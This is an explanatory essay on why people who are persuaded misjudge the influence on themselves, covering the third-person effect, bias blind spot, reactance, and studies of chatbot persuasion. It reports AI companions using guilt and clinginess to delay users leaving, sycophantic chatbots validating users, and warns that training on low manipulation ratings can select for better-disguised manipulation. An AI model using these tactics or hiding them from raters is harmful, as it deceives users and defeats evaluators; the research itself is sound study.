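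Even a perfect record of a change of mind would not show what caused it. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. They must have noticed that they now had an answer, but fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some of them a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and those people credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

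The woman in the care home example may likewise see that her rating rose from 30 to 60 and say that the inspection report persuaded her. To check explanations like hers, researchers could randomly assign participants to a chatbot that quotes the report without mentioning the stairs or one that mentions the stairs without quoting the report. If only the second chatbot raised support for the move, the report would be unlikely to explain most people's change of mind, however many of them cited it. Researchers could also ask outsiders to guess what persuaded the participants, and see whether the participants' own explanations were more accurate. Whether the stairs were a good reason for her to change her mind would still depend on how steady her father is on his feet.

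## Believing that others are influenced more than oneself

The woman in the care home example credits the inspection report for her change of mind, yet she might expect other families to give in to the hint about the stairs. People who encounter a persuasive message in the mass media generally suppose that it affects others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this pattern the *third-person effect* in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). Monck's *The Third Person Effect* describes two American surveys from 1945 that fit the pattern. Nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes towards Jews in the United States, but in one of the surveys over half expected other people's attitudes to change.

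*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) describes a related belief, that biases distort other people's judgments but not one's own. The third-person effect concerns how much a message influences people, while the bias blind spot concerns whether something distorts their judgment. For example, a voter may admit that a chatbot influenced her as much as her neighbour, but think that it changed her mind because its arguments were good and his because he believes whatever he hears. Because she sees bias only in him, she would report that she was persuaded and he was manipulated.

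In the first survey by Pronin and colleagues, 24 Stanford students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they showed eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. They gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Students at a selective university might really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but remained (5.05 against 5.85). These students claimed no advantage in procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take, which are failings that people eventually notice in themselves, whereas they may never notice that flattery has worked on them.

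A third survey, of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, compared a wider range of biases. The travellers thought they were less prone than others to biases that people seldom notice in themselves, and about equally prone to the rest. But the hard-to-notice biases also tended to be more embarrassing, so the travellers' answers may partly reflect vanity rather than unawareness.

### How large the gap is, and when it reverses

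A meta-analysis published in 2000 pooled 121 effect sizes from 32 studies of the third-person effect. The average gap between participants' estimates of the effect on others and on themselves was *r* = 0.50, or about 1.15 standard deviations by the usual conversion. The gap was larger in samples of college students than in others.

*Understanding the third-person perception* (Sun, Pan and Shen, 2008) pooled 372 effect sizes from 106 studies and found that the gap between perceived influence on others and on oneself depends partly on whether the message's influence seems desirable. The average gap was 0.86 standard deviations for undesirable messages, 0.65 for ambiguous ones and −0.17 for desirable ones, as quoted in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses* (Moser, Paul and colleagues, 2024). The negative figure means that people rated themselves as slightly more influenced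 than others, but its confidence interval included zero.

Moser and colleagues suspected that the desirable messages were too varied to reveal a real reversal. Someone who dislikes rap may say that a rap song against violence had no effect on her, even though she agrees with its message. When they kept only the studies of advertising, the gap was 0.83 for undesirable advertisements and −0.47 for desirable ones, though the second figure is based on only seven effect sizes. They also reanalysed data on public service advertisements from a 2017 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and found a gap of −0.16, compared with Eisend's −0.09. They had excluded studies they considered unsuitable, so the size of the reversal depends on their choices.

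People are therefore more willing to admit an influence when they can be proud of it. A chatbot that encourages exercise and one that sells useless supplements could influence their users equally, but users of the first could be more likely to say they were influenced.

The gap also depends on who the others are. *Perceived self-other differences in persuasibility* (Duck, Hogg and Terry, 1998) reports an experiment with 121 people in which the gap was larger when participants compared themselves with people who differed from them personally. Whether the others belonged to the participant's own group made no difference in that experiment.

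### Which of the two ratings is wrong

If people compare themselves with other members of their own group, they can't all be right that the others are more easily influenced. But the gap alone doesn't show where the mistake lies. Let *s* be the average rating of influence on oneself, *o* the average rating of influence on others, and *a* the actual average influence, all on the same scale. Then

*o* − *s* = (*o* − *a*) + (*a* − *s*).

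The first bracket is how far people overestimate the effect on others, and the second is how far they underestimate the effect on themselves. A gap of 2 points could come entirely from either one. Davison wondered whether people underestimate effects on themselves more than they overestimate effects on others.

Early studies disagreed about whether people estimate an article's influence more accurately for themselves or for others. In 1991, Albert Gunther compared people who had read a critical article about a police chief with people who had not, and asked the readers how much the article had changed their own opinion and other people's. Their estimates for themselves were closer to the measured effect. A 1988 study by Cohen and colleagues, using a similar method, found that estimates for others were closer. Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves*, point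 out that both studies measured opinions with one kind of question and perceived change with another. A reader who marks "+2" on a scale of perceived change doesn't necessarily mean that her opinion moved two points on the attitude scale.

Douglas and Sutton used the same statements to measure how much students' views changed and how much change the students saw in themselves and others. In their first experiment, New Zealand psychology students rated six statements about gun control from 1 to 7. A week later, 65 of them read an article against gun control and rated the statements four more times, giving their present view, their view before reading as they remembered it, and their guesses at their classmates' views now and before. The change a student saw in herself is the difference between her present and remembered views, and the change she saw in others is the difference between her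 two guesses. The measured change is the difference between her present view and her rating from a week earlier.

Two further experiments used a message about fossil fuels, with a control group that read nothing as the baseline. In *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories*, Douglas and Sutton (2008) repeated that design with 96 British students, using claims that Princess Diana's death was no accident.

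| Message | Participants | Change seen in self | Change seen in others | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against gun control | 65 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| In favour of fossil fuels | 87 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Against fossil fuels | 92 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Diana conspiracy theories | 96 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Participants significantly underestimated how much they themselves had changed in all four experiments. In the Diana experiment, they perceived about a sixth of the change. They underestimated it even for the environmental message, whose influence the researchers had expected people to be happy to admit. However, the researchers did not check whether participants thought the message desirable, and many already agreed with it so strongly that they could hardly agree more.

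Measured change is the present view minus the starting view, and perceived change is the present view minus the remembered view. The present view is the same in both, so the change that people miss equals the remembered view minus the starting view. In the Diana experiment, readers remembered an average agreement of 2.53, while the control group's actual average was 1.75. The difference, 0.78, is the whole underestimate. Readers remembered disagreeing with the conspiracy theories, but less firmly than the control group did. Their memories had shifted towards their present views, like those of Wolfe and Williams's students.

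The evidence that people are right about others is weaker. Douglas and Sutton infer it from finding no significant difference between the estimated and measured change, but the Diana data are also compatible with participants underestimating the change in others by half a point. Participants also overestimated where their fellow students stood, guessing that they had moved from 2.42 to 3.13, when the real averages were 1.75 without the material and 2.68 with it. The estimated change came close to the measured change because both guesses were too high by similar amounts.

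Most studies of the third-person effect instead ask respondents directly how much a message influences them and how much it influences others. Douglas and Sutton included such questions in their first three experiments. The gap between the two answers correlated with the gap calculated from the attitude ratings in the second experiment (*r* = 0.40), but the correlation was close to zero in the other two. The direct questions may therefore measure people's general beliefs about their own independence more than the changes they would report on a particular topic.

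### Looking inward at oneself and outward at others

According to Pronin, the bias blind spot arises because people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts and motives, but judge others by what they do. Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, found that participants gave more weight to introspection than to behaviour when assessing bias in themselves, but not when assessing it in others. The participants also thought this was the right way to assess themselves.

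A customer in the bookshop experiment might ask herself why she picked a sponsored thriller, and find a liking for thrillers but no wish to please the chatbot. When her friend picks the book that the chatbot praised most, she sees only the praise and his choice, so she concludes that he fell for a sales pitch. He would have found equally innocent motives if he had asked himself the same question. Introspection often misses the causes of a judgment, so finding no bias that way is weak evidence that there was none.

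*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) considers two other explanations. People who claim to be less biased may be better thinkers, or the gap may result from how participants interpret the researchers' questions. Two more experiments by Pronin and colleagues are evidence against the idea that people who claim to be less biased are right.

In one study, 79 of 91 Stanford students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that they had, and the other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest. If "average" means the middle student and the 91 were typical of Stanford, only about 45 of them could have been better than average, so about 15 of the 60 must have been wrong.

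In the other experiment, pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the researchers told one member of each pair, chosen at random, that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid than her partner did. Students in those pairs thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (4.30 out of 7) more than their own score had influenced their own opinion (3.57). This can't be because the judges reasoned better than their partners, since each student was both judge and partner. However, when the researchers asked directly about a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was too small to be significant.

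After reading about a bias in general, most of the 79 students were still convinced that it did not apply to them. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, found a similar obstacle when they taught students to recognise advertisements that rely on a false authority, such as an actor dressed as an expert. In one experiment, some students learned about the tactic and read that people like them were vulnerable to it. Others rated an advertisement and were then told that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. These students resisted later advertisements of the same kind more than those who had only had the lesson.

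The demonstration showed students what they had just done, which is the kind of evidence they would normally use to judge someone else. A lesson about tactics adds to people's persuasion knowledge, but they may use that knowledge only to explain why other people buy things. However, the experiment doesn't show that the students had become accurate about themselves, because someone who has just learned that an actor fooled her may distrust the next advertisement out of embarrassment.

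### Asking whether other people would be manipulated

The question "Would this manipulate other people?" lets a persuadee describe a tactic as effective without admitting that it worked on her. Her answer is also easier to check than an answer about herself. A randomised experiment can estimate how many customers a chatbot persuaded, and a researcher can compare each participant's guess with that estimate.

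In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, about 61 per cent of customers chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot and 27 per cent with the neutral one. A researcher could describe both chatbots to customers and ask how many people out of 100 would choose a sponsored book with each. Suppose the average answers were 55 and 25, but only 5 per cent of customers thought the persuasive chatbot had changed their own choice. Customers would then have estimated the chatbot's effect on others well, but many of those it persuaded would not have recognised its effect on themselves. The researcher should ask customers about their own choice before asking about other people, because the second question reveals that the shop was promoting certain books.

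Answers about other people are also biased. McLeod, Detenber and Eveland (2001), in *Behind the third-person effect*, found that people estimate effects on others with a simple theory in which more exposure produces more influence, but consider more conditions when estimating effects on themselves. Someone using the simple theory might think that a chatbot that repeats its message 20 times is very dangerous and overlook one that leaves out a single important fact. She may also imagine the others as more gullible than the chatbot's real users. Researchers can reduce that problem by asking about a specific group, such as other participants in the study, as Douglas and Sutton did with classmates.

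The wording is also a problem because researchers can use randomised data to measure how far a chatbot moves people, but not to establish whether it manipulated them. Respondents who think little of other people's judgment may say that even an honest advocate would manipulate those people. Researchers should therefore ask the same question of participants who talked to an honest chatbot, so that they can subtract this general distrust.

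A persuadee also has no special authority over what other people accept. Her opinion about the effect on strangers is closer to a coder's judgment, and she has usually had less time than a coder to study the transcript. She might still have learned something from the conversation that an outsider would miss. To find out, researchers could ask for the same estimates from people who had read only a short description of the chatbot, much as Nisbett and Bellows did with their observers. If the outsiders' estimates were just as accurate, the persuadees' answers would probably reflect common beliefs about persuasion.

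## Why influence that works often goes unnoticed

A company that wants to know whether its sales chatbot manipulates people might survey the customers who bought something. Those customers are a poor sample, because anyone who saw through the chatbot may have left without buying. The reasoning behind this worry is simple:

1. People who notice an attempt to influence them tend to resist it.
2. People who resist are less likely to be moved.
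3. So people who noticed the attempt are rarer among those it moved than among everyone who faced it.

Suppose the chatbot talks to 1,000 people, and 300 of them notice that it is trying to influence them. If it moves 20 per cent of those who notice and 50 per cent of those who don't, it moves 60 + 350 = 410 people. Only 60 of those 410 noticed, about 15 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of everyone it talked to. If noticing had no effect and the chatbot moved half of each group, it would move 150 + 350 = 500 people, and 30 per cent of them would have noticed, the same share as among all 1,000.

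More generally, let *n* be the share of people who notice, *p* the share of noticers who are moved, and *q* the share of the others who are moved. The share of successes that were noticed is

*np* / (*np* + (1 − *n*)*q*),

which is smaller than *n* whenever *p* is smaller than *q*.

Despite this gap, most successful influence can still be noticed if the attempt is obvious enough. Even with no resistance, 70 per cent of the successes in the example would have gone unnoticed, because 70 per cent of people noticed nothing. Resistance raises that figure to 85 per cent. If the chatbot were so blatant that 900 people noticed, it would move 180 of them and 50 of the other 100, so 78 per cent of the people it moved would have noticed, even though noticers resisted as strongly as before.

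### Whether noticing makes people resist

The psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, published in 1966, explains why people might resist persuasion. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) reviews the theory and the research on it. Brehm assumed that people believe they are free to act, feel and think in certain ways. If someone threatens one of these freedoms, people want to restore it, especially if it matters a lot to them. A student who reads a poster against drinking may restore her freedom by having a drink or by thinking worse of whoever made the poster. A persuadee could therefore give in to a chatbot and then rate it harshly.

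The theory also implies that people cannot feel a threat to a freedom they do not know they have. If a chatbot never mentions the cheapest pension fund, a customer who has not heard of it has no reason to feel that anyone is keeping her from choosing it.

Brehm thought researchers could not measure reactance directly. For decades they inferred it from a message's failure or backfiring, so they could not use it as an independent explanation of that result. In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four ways of measuring it in experiments on flossing and drinking. They treated reactance as counterarguing, as anger, as both with separate effects, or as both combined in a single state. The combined version fitted the data best. Researchers measure it by asking participants to rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, and to write down what they thought while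 reading it. Coders then count the negative thoughts about the message. A 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains, covering 20 studies and 4,942 people, also favoured the combined version.

Those results concern how to measure reactance, not how much it reduces persuasion. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found that language threatening people's freedom increased reactance (*r* = 0.20). Angrier people were less persuaded (*r* = −0.23), as were people with more negative thoughts (*r* = −0.18). With a similarly modest correlation of −0.2 between noticing and being moved, if the chatbot in the example still moved 410 people, about 78 of them (19 per cent) would have noticed, compared with 15 per cent in the original example and 30 per cent of people overall.

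Reactance is also a response to pressure, which is different from noticing an attempt to persuade. People who read that they "must" floss and people who read that they might consider it can both tell that the message is meant to persuade them, but the first group has more reason to be annoyed. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 10,658 people and found that the results broadly fitted reactance theory but varied significantly between studies.

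Research on persuasion knowledge comes closer to testing the effect of noticing influence. According to *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), most studies find that people who use such knowledge cope more actively with persuasion and judge marketers' actions less favourably, though the findings vary considerably. A customer can also think less of a brand and still buy its products.

Even when people who notice an influence attempt are moved less by it, noticing may not be the reason. A sceptical person may be quicker to spot a sales pitch and harder to persuade, which would produce the same gap between *p* and *q* even if noticing had no effect. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by randomly choosing who gets help with noticing, as Smith and colleagues did with their warnings about a manipulative chatbot. The large effect of those warnings is strong evidence that exposing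 manipulation can make people resist it. But someone who merely becomes suspicious may resist less than those participants, who learned the chatbot's tactics and aim.

### People who notice and give in anyway

Noticing a tactic does not necessarily remove the feeling that makes it work. A man whose mother sighs that she will manage on her own at Christmas may know she is trying to make him feel guilty and still come home, because he would rather give in than feel the guilt.

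In 2025, researchers studied a similar situation with AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. They had an AI model pose as a user on six popular apps, exchange a few messages and then say goodbye. On five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies to the goodbye used an emotionally manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used no such tactics.

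The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

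| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids her to go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer before she goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Complains that she is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
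| Says it exists only for her and needs her | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking for longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing worked best, increasing the number of messages by more than 14 times the neutral group's average. Curiosity helped explain its effect. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five replies, but not why they stayed longer. The researchers found no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept people talking. But participants reported these feelings only after the conversation ended, so an argument with the chatbot could have caused some of their anger.

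Anger is half of what Dillard and Shen mean by reactance, so resistance here may have contributed to the tactic's intended result. One participant asked the companion whether it was threatening them, and that question counted as engagement, whereas an angry reply to a salesperson usually means there was no sale. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the researchers found that 75 per cent of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite. The companion had delayed them without changing their minds, which is a success for an app that profits from longer conversations.

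Readers in the second experiment rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. They judged the grabbed arm and the declaration of need most harshly, and were more likely to say that the company deserved to be sued for them. The promise of one more thing, which was the most effective tactic, did not significantly increase their intention to quit or criticise the app, and neither did the complaint about leaving early. The declaration of need had the smallest effect on engagement but drew one of the strongest negative reactions.

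Different people supplied the ratings and the engagement data, so the experiments don't show whether the participants who recognised a tactic were the ones who stayed. The readers also judged only a few lines and had no conversation to keep up, which put them in much the same position as coders.

### Advice that people knew was tailored to them

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked people advised by a chatbot what they had noticed. They had 240 American investors rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with the chatbot and rank them again. The companies were similarly attractive, so several rankings were reasonable. The chatbot always argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, but presented it as its own judgment.

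For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to personal facts and values they had given at the start, such as their job, income and stage of life. Everyone received the same evidence about the companies. Participants who received tailored arguments were more likely to feel that the advice was tailored to them and drew on information about them (an average rating of 5.57 out of 7, against 3.39 for the others). They also felt more influenced (5.20 against 4.46). Yet 59.2 per cent of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others, and they moved further towards the chatbot's ranking. The two groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy, likeable, intelligent or correct they thought the chatbot was.

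Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising influence is not the same as resisting it. The results partly support this, because tailoring still had an effect in a group that could generally tell it was happening. But noticing may have weakened that effect. Suppose 72 per cent of the tailored group noticed, and the chatbot changed the rankings of 55 per cent of those who noticed and 70 per cent of those who did not. The total would be 59 per cent, as in the experiment. To measure the effect of noticing, the researchers would have had to give everyone the same tailored advice and point out the tailoring to a random half.

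Participants may also have noticed the tailoring but not what the researchers had concealed. An investor can see that a chatbot keeps mentioning her job and assume that it is trying to be useful. She has less reason to suspect that it would have argued just as firmly for the opposite ranking if assigned to do so.

Scepticism about the advice offered little protection either. Participants who started further from the chatbot's ranking thought it less correct but moved further towards it, partly because they had further to go. As a share of that distance, they moved about as much as those who started closer.

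Feeling influenced should be treated separately from noticing an attempt to influence, because the feeling concerns the effect. If people report the effect on themselves accurately, those who were influenced should report it *more* often. The argument about resistance implies only that fewer of them will have noticed the attempt. Combining both questions in one score could therefore cancel out the pattern researchers are looking for.

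### Low ratings from the people who were moved

If noticing manipulation makes people even moderately resistant to it, those who were persuaded can be expected to give low manipulation ratings, however common manipulation is. They can also be expected to give low ratings if the persuader was honest. Low ratings therefore can't show that a persuader was honest, and a lack of complaints isn't evidence of especially skilful manipulation.

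Surveying everyone who faced the persuader, including those who walked away, solves part of the problem. In the original example, a survey of all 1,000 people would find that 30 per cent had noticed, twice the share among the 410 who were moved. A company can't tell which of its buyers the chatbot moved, but it would learn more by comparing buyers with non-buyers than by asking buyers alone.

Guilt trips and clingy chatbots also suggest that manipulation can work without being hidden, although philosophers dispute whether such open pressure counts as manipulation. If manipulation must be covert, as Smith and colleagues define it, then manipulated people fail to notice it partly by definition, and no survey could show otherwise.

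### Training a chatbot to seem less manipulative

A developer might try to make a chatbot safer by training it to get low scores for perceived manipulation. The chatbot can achieve this by manipulating people less or by manipulating them less noticeably, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

In the original example, 300 people noticed the attempt and the chatbot moved 410. Suppose training produces a version whose tactics are equally manipulative but better disguised, so that only 100 people notice. If noticing has the same effect as before, this version moves 20 of those 100 and 450 of the other 900, or 470 in total. Complaints could fall by two thirds while the number of people moved rises by 60. A developer who rewards both sales and low manipulation scores would prefer this version to the original, and might prefer it to an honest chatbot that sells less.

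Disguise can also make a chatbot less effective. In the book-choice experiment by Salvi and colleagues, when the chatbot was told to conceal its intent, fewer people noticed the persuasion, but fewer chose sponsored books. But training can select, from many disguised versions, those that lose the least effectiveness. Of the five replies to a goodbye, a company that wanted long conversations and few departing users would keep the one that promises one more thing and drop the one that describes grabbing the user's arm.

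The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training on user feedback could make AI-generated content more persuasive, and that manipulation is hard to prevent through training because it is hard to detect. The companion experiments suggest that readers can detect some of it, since they rated even the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Developers could use such ratings only to test the finished chatbot, not to train it, and collect them from people who read the conversations but didn't take part in them. If developers then retrained the chatbot until it passed, they would be selecting for tactics that those raters miss too.

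## Agreement with the conclusion as a source of the verdict

A person persuaded by a chatbot may rate it as fair simply because she now likes its conclusion, while someone who dislikes the conclusion may call the same words manipulative for that reason. The ratings therefore partly measure agreement, so ranking two chatbots by them may only show which one took the more popular side.

Researchers can test whether agreement with the conclusion affects the verdict by holding the tactic fixed and changing only the conclusion. Suppose the same frightening photograph appears on two posters, one for stricter gun laws and one for looser ones. If people judge the tactic alone, supporters and opponents of gun control should not differ in which poster they find more manipulative. If each side rates the other side's poster as more manipulative, something besides the photograph is affecting the ratings.

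### The same nudge with different politics

In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) ran this test on nudges. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding any option or changing its cost much, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Critics often call nudges manipulative.

In the first experiment, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five nudges. The researchers randomly paired four of the nudges with political examples and presented the fifth without one. Two examples had liberal aims (getting poor people to claim food assistance, and teaching safe sex in schools), and two had conservative aims (getting rich people to claim tax breaks, and teaching intelligent design). Participants had to put the example aside and judge the nudge as a general approach to policy. They rated how far they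 supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative it was, and the researchers averaged the six ratings.

Three more experiments used only automatic enrolment. The last two columns of the table give the expected advantage, in standard deviations, of a nudge whose example or sponsor suited the participant's politics.

| Participants | What varied | "Very liberal" | "Very conservative" |
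|---|---|---|---|
| 462 adults | Liberal or conservative aims | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 adults | Enforced under Obama or Bush | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Food assistance or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 48 mayors | Safe sex or intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The first result is the most secure (*p* < .001). The second is borderline (*p* = .05), and *p* rose to .12 when Tannenbaum and colleagues included 73 people who already knew the pension law. The mayors' figures are the largest in the table, but they come from a very small sample (*p* = .079). In the second experiment, the law was the same in both versions and both presidents had in fact enforced it, so participants were apparently reacting to the persuader as well as to the aim.

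When the researchers left out the political examples and sponsors, ratings had almost no correlation with political views (0.00 in the first experiment and −0.06 in the second), so liberals and conservatives did not disagree about nudges as such. Some people did object on principle, since more libertarian participants rated the nudges lower when no example was given (*r* = −0.22). When there was an example, though, people's opinion of its aim predicted their ratings about three times as strongly as their libertarianism did. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that people answer the easier question of whether they like the aim or the sponsor instead of the harder one about the method.

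Only one of the six ratings was about manipulation, and participants were judging a description of a policy tool that nobody had just used on them. A persuadee knows more about what happened to her than these readers knew about the nudges, so her verdict might depend less on whether she agrees with the conclusion, but she also has more at stake.

### Two audiences for the same news

Older research compares how audiences that disagree judge the same message. In September 1982, militiamen massacred civilians in two Beirut refugee camps shortly after the Israeli army moved into the west of the city. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. The students rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) through 5 (fair) to 9 (biased in favour of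 Israel). The 68 pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and the 27 pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the news was biased against its own side.

The two groups also reported different content. Pro-Arab students thought that 42 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 26 per cent unfavourable. Pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57 per cent. This difference did not fully explain their disagreement about bias, which remained when the analysis held perceived content constant. Vallone and colleagues propose that partisans compare a report with what they believe to be the whole truth. Someone sure that one side is almost entirely to blame will think a report that divides the blame is slanted.

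A chatbot that summarises both sides of a dispute fairly could therefore annoy people on both sides and get worse ratings than one that tells each user she is right. Averages can also hide the problem. The midpoint between 2.9 and 6.7 is 4.8, which looks like a verdict of "fair", though neither group gave that verdict.

The effect seems to occur only in people who care about the issue. In an earlier study, Vallone and colleagues waited until the 1980 election was over, then showed supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan articles about it. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias, and few of the participants still had strong feelings about either candidate. This confound may therefore affect a test of a chatbot that recommends pension funds less than a test of one that discusses abortion.

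### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them excessively. It is a useful case because a sycophantic chatbot can be thoroughly one-sided while always reaching a conclusion the user likes.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In that experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with a chatbot. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, a second with one told to question their views and introduce other perspectives, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

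According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, a validating chatbot made participants' attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, while a disagreeing one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Participants' certainty rose by 4.04 points with the validating chatbot. Although the two chatbots moved attitudes by similar amounts, participants saw the validating one as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased.

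In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts while others only agreed or disagreed. Validation made attitudes more extreme than disagreement did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Without facts, validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. The chatbots persuaded people through the facts they selected, which a coder could have detected by checking what they left out.

The instructions in these experiments differed in more than the conclusion, however. Questioning someone's beliefs is more noticeable than affirming them, so the disagreeing chatbot may have seemed pushier whatever it concluded. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the conclusion. In that study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Before the conversations began, the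 researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They told both to be polite and empathic.

People who talked to the approving version were 1.04 points more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two more experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. An approving reply raised their conviction that they were right by 2.04 and 1.53 points and lowered their willingness to make repairs by 1.45 and 1.03. Across the three experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the approving adviser more and were more inclined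 to use it again.

The evidence is more mixed on whether the approving version seemed more objective. Participants wrote a short reflection on the chatbot. In the preprint of their article, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to find reflections that called the chatbot objective, fair or unbiased. Such remarks appeared in 7 per cent of reflections on the approving version and 8 per cent of those on the disapproving one, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike Rathje and colleagues, they found no sign that agreement made a chatbot look more objective. But few participants mentioned objectivity unprompted, so the measure could have missed a real difference.

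In one of the two experiments with imagined dilemmas, the 801 participants rated the adviser's objectivity directly. The approving reply had a larger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that perceived objectivity amplifies the reply's influence. The reply's influence could also have raised the objectivity ratings, since a person who has just accepted that she did nothing wrong has a reason to think the adviser who told her so is objective.

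The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore come from participants' pleasure at being told they were right, their resentment at being told they were wrong, or both. In the live conversations, the gap in trust was under half a point on a 0-to-7 scale, so agreement was far from the only thing that determined the ratings.

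People can recognise sycophancy when a questionnaire asks about it specifically. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, and almost as much higher for uncritical agreement. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), researchers asked 24 users to describe any differences between two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, without hinting that there were any. Most could not tell the response styles apart, and many credited the differences they did see to their own prompting. The chatbots in the first study may have been more exaggerated, but the wording of the questions probably mattered too. An evaluator will learn more by asking whether a chatbot ever challenged the user than by asking whether it was biased.

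### Better detection or mere dislike

A reader who dislikes a conclusion may be more credible than these results suggest, because she has a motive to look for faults and some of the faults she finds are real. Vallone and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same pair of studies on whether it deters crime. Participants pointed out obvious flaws in a study's methods only when its results contradicted their beliefs. The flaws were real, and the readers who agreed with the results missed them. Similarly, a user who disagrees with a chatbot may notice an invented deadline that a user who agrees with it misses.

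The news study is ambiguous on this point. Students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side, which fits the idea that knowledge helps people notice what a report leaves out. But knowledgeable students on the two sides saw opposite biases. Each group may have correctly noticed omissions that hurt its own side and overlooked those that hurt the other. Vallone and colleagues did not analyse the content of the broadcasts, so we can't tell which group was more accurate.

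To settle the matter, experiments have to vary the tactic as well as agreement. In a crossed design, researchers record each participant's opinion and randomly assign her a chatbot that argues for it or against it. Independently, they assign a version that uses a particular tactic, such as the invented deadline, or one that makes the same case without it. Coders confirm that only the first version uses the tactic. Participants then say whether the chatbot was manipulative.

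The table gives invented results for people who agree with the conclusion, and two possible results for people who disagree.

| Participants | Said yes, tactic present | Said yes, tactic absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 50% | 16% | 34 points |
| Disagree, mere dislike | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| Disagree, better detection | 84% | 16% | 68 points |

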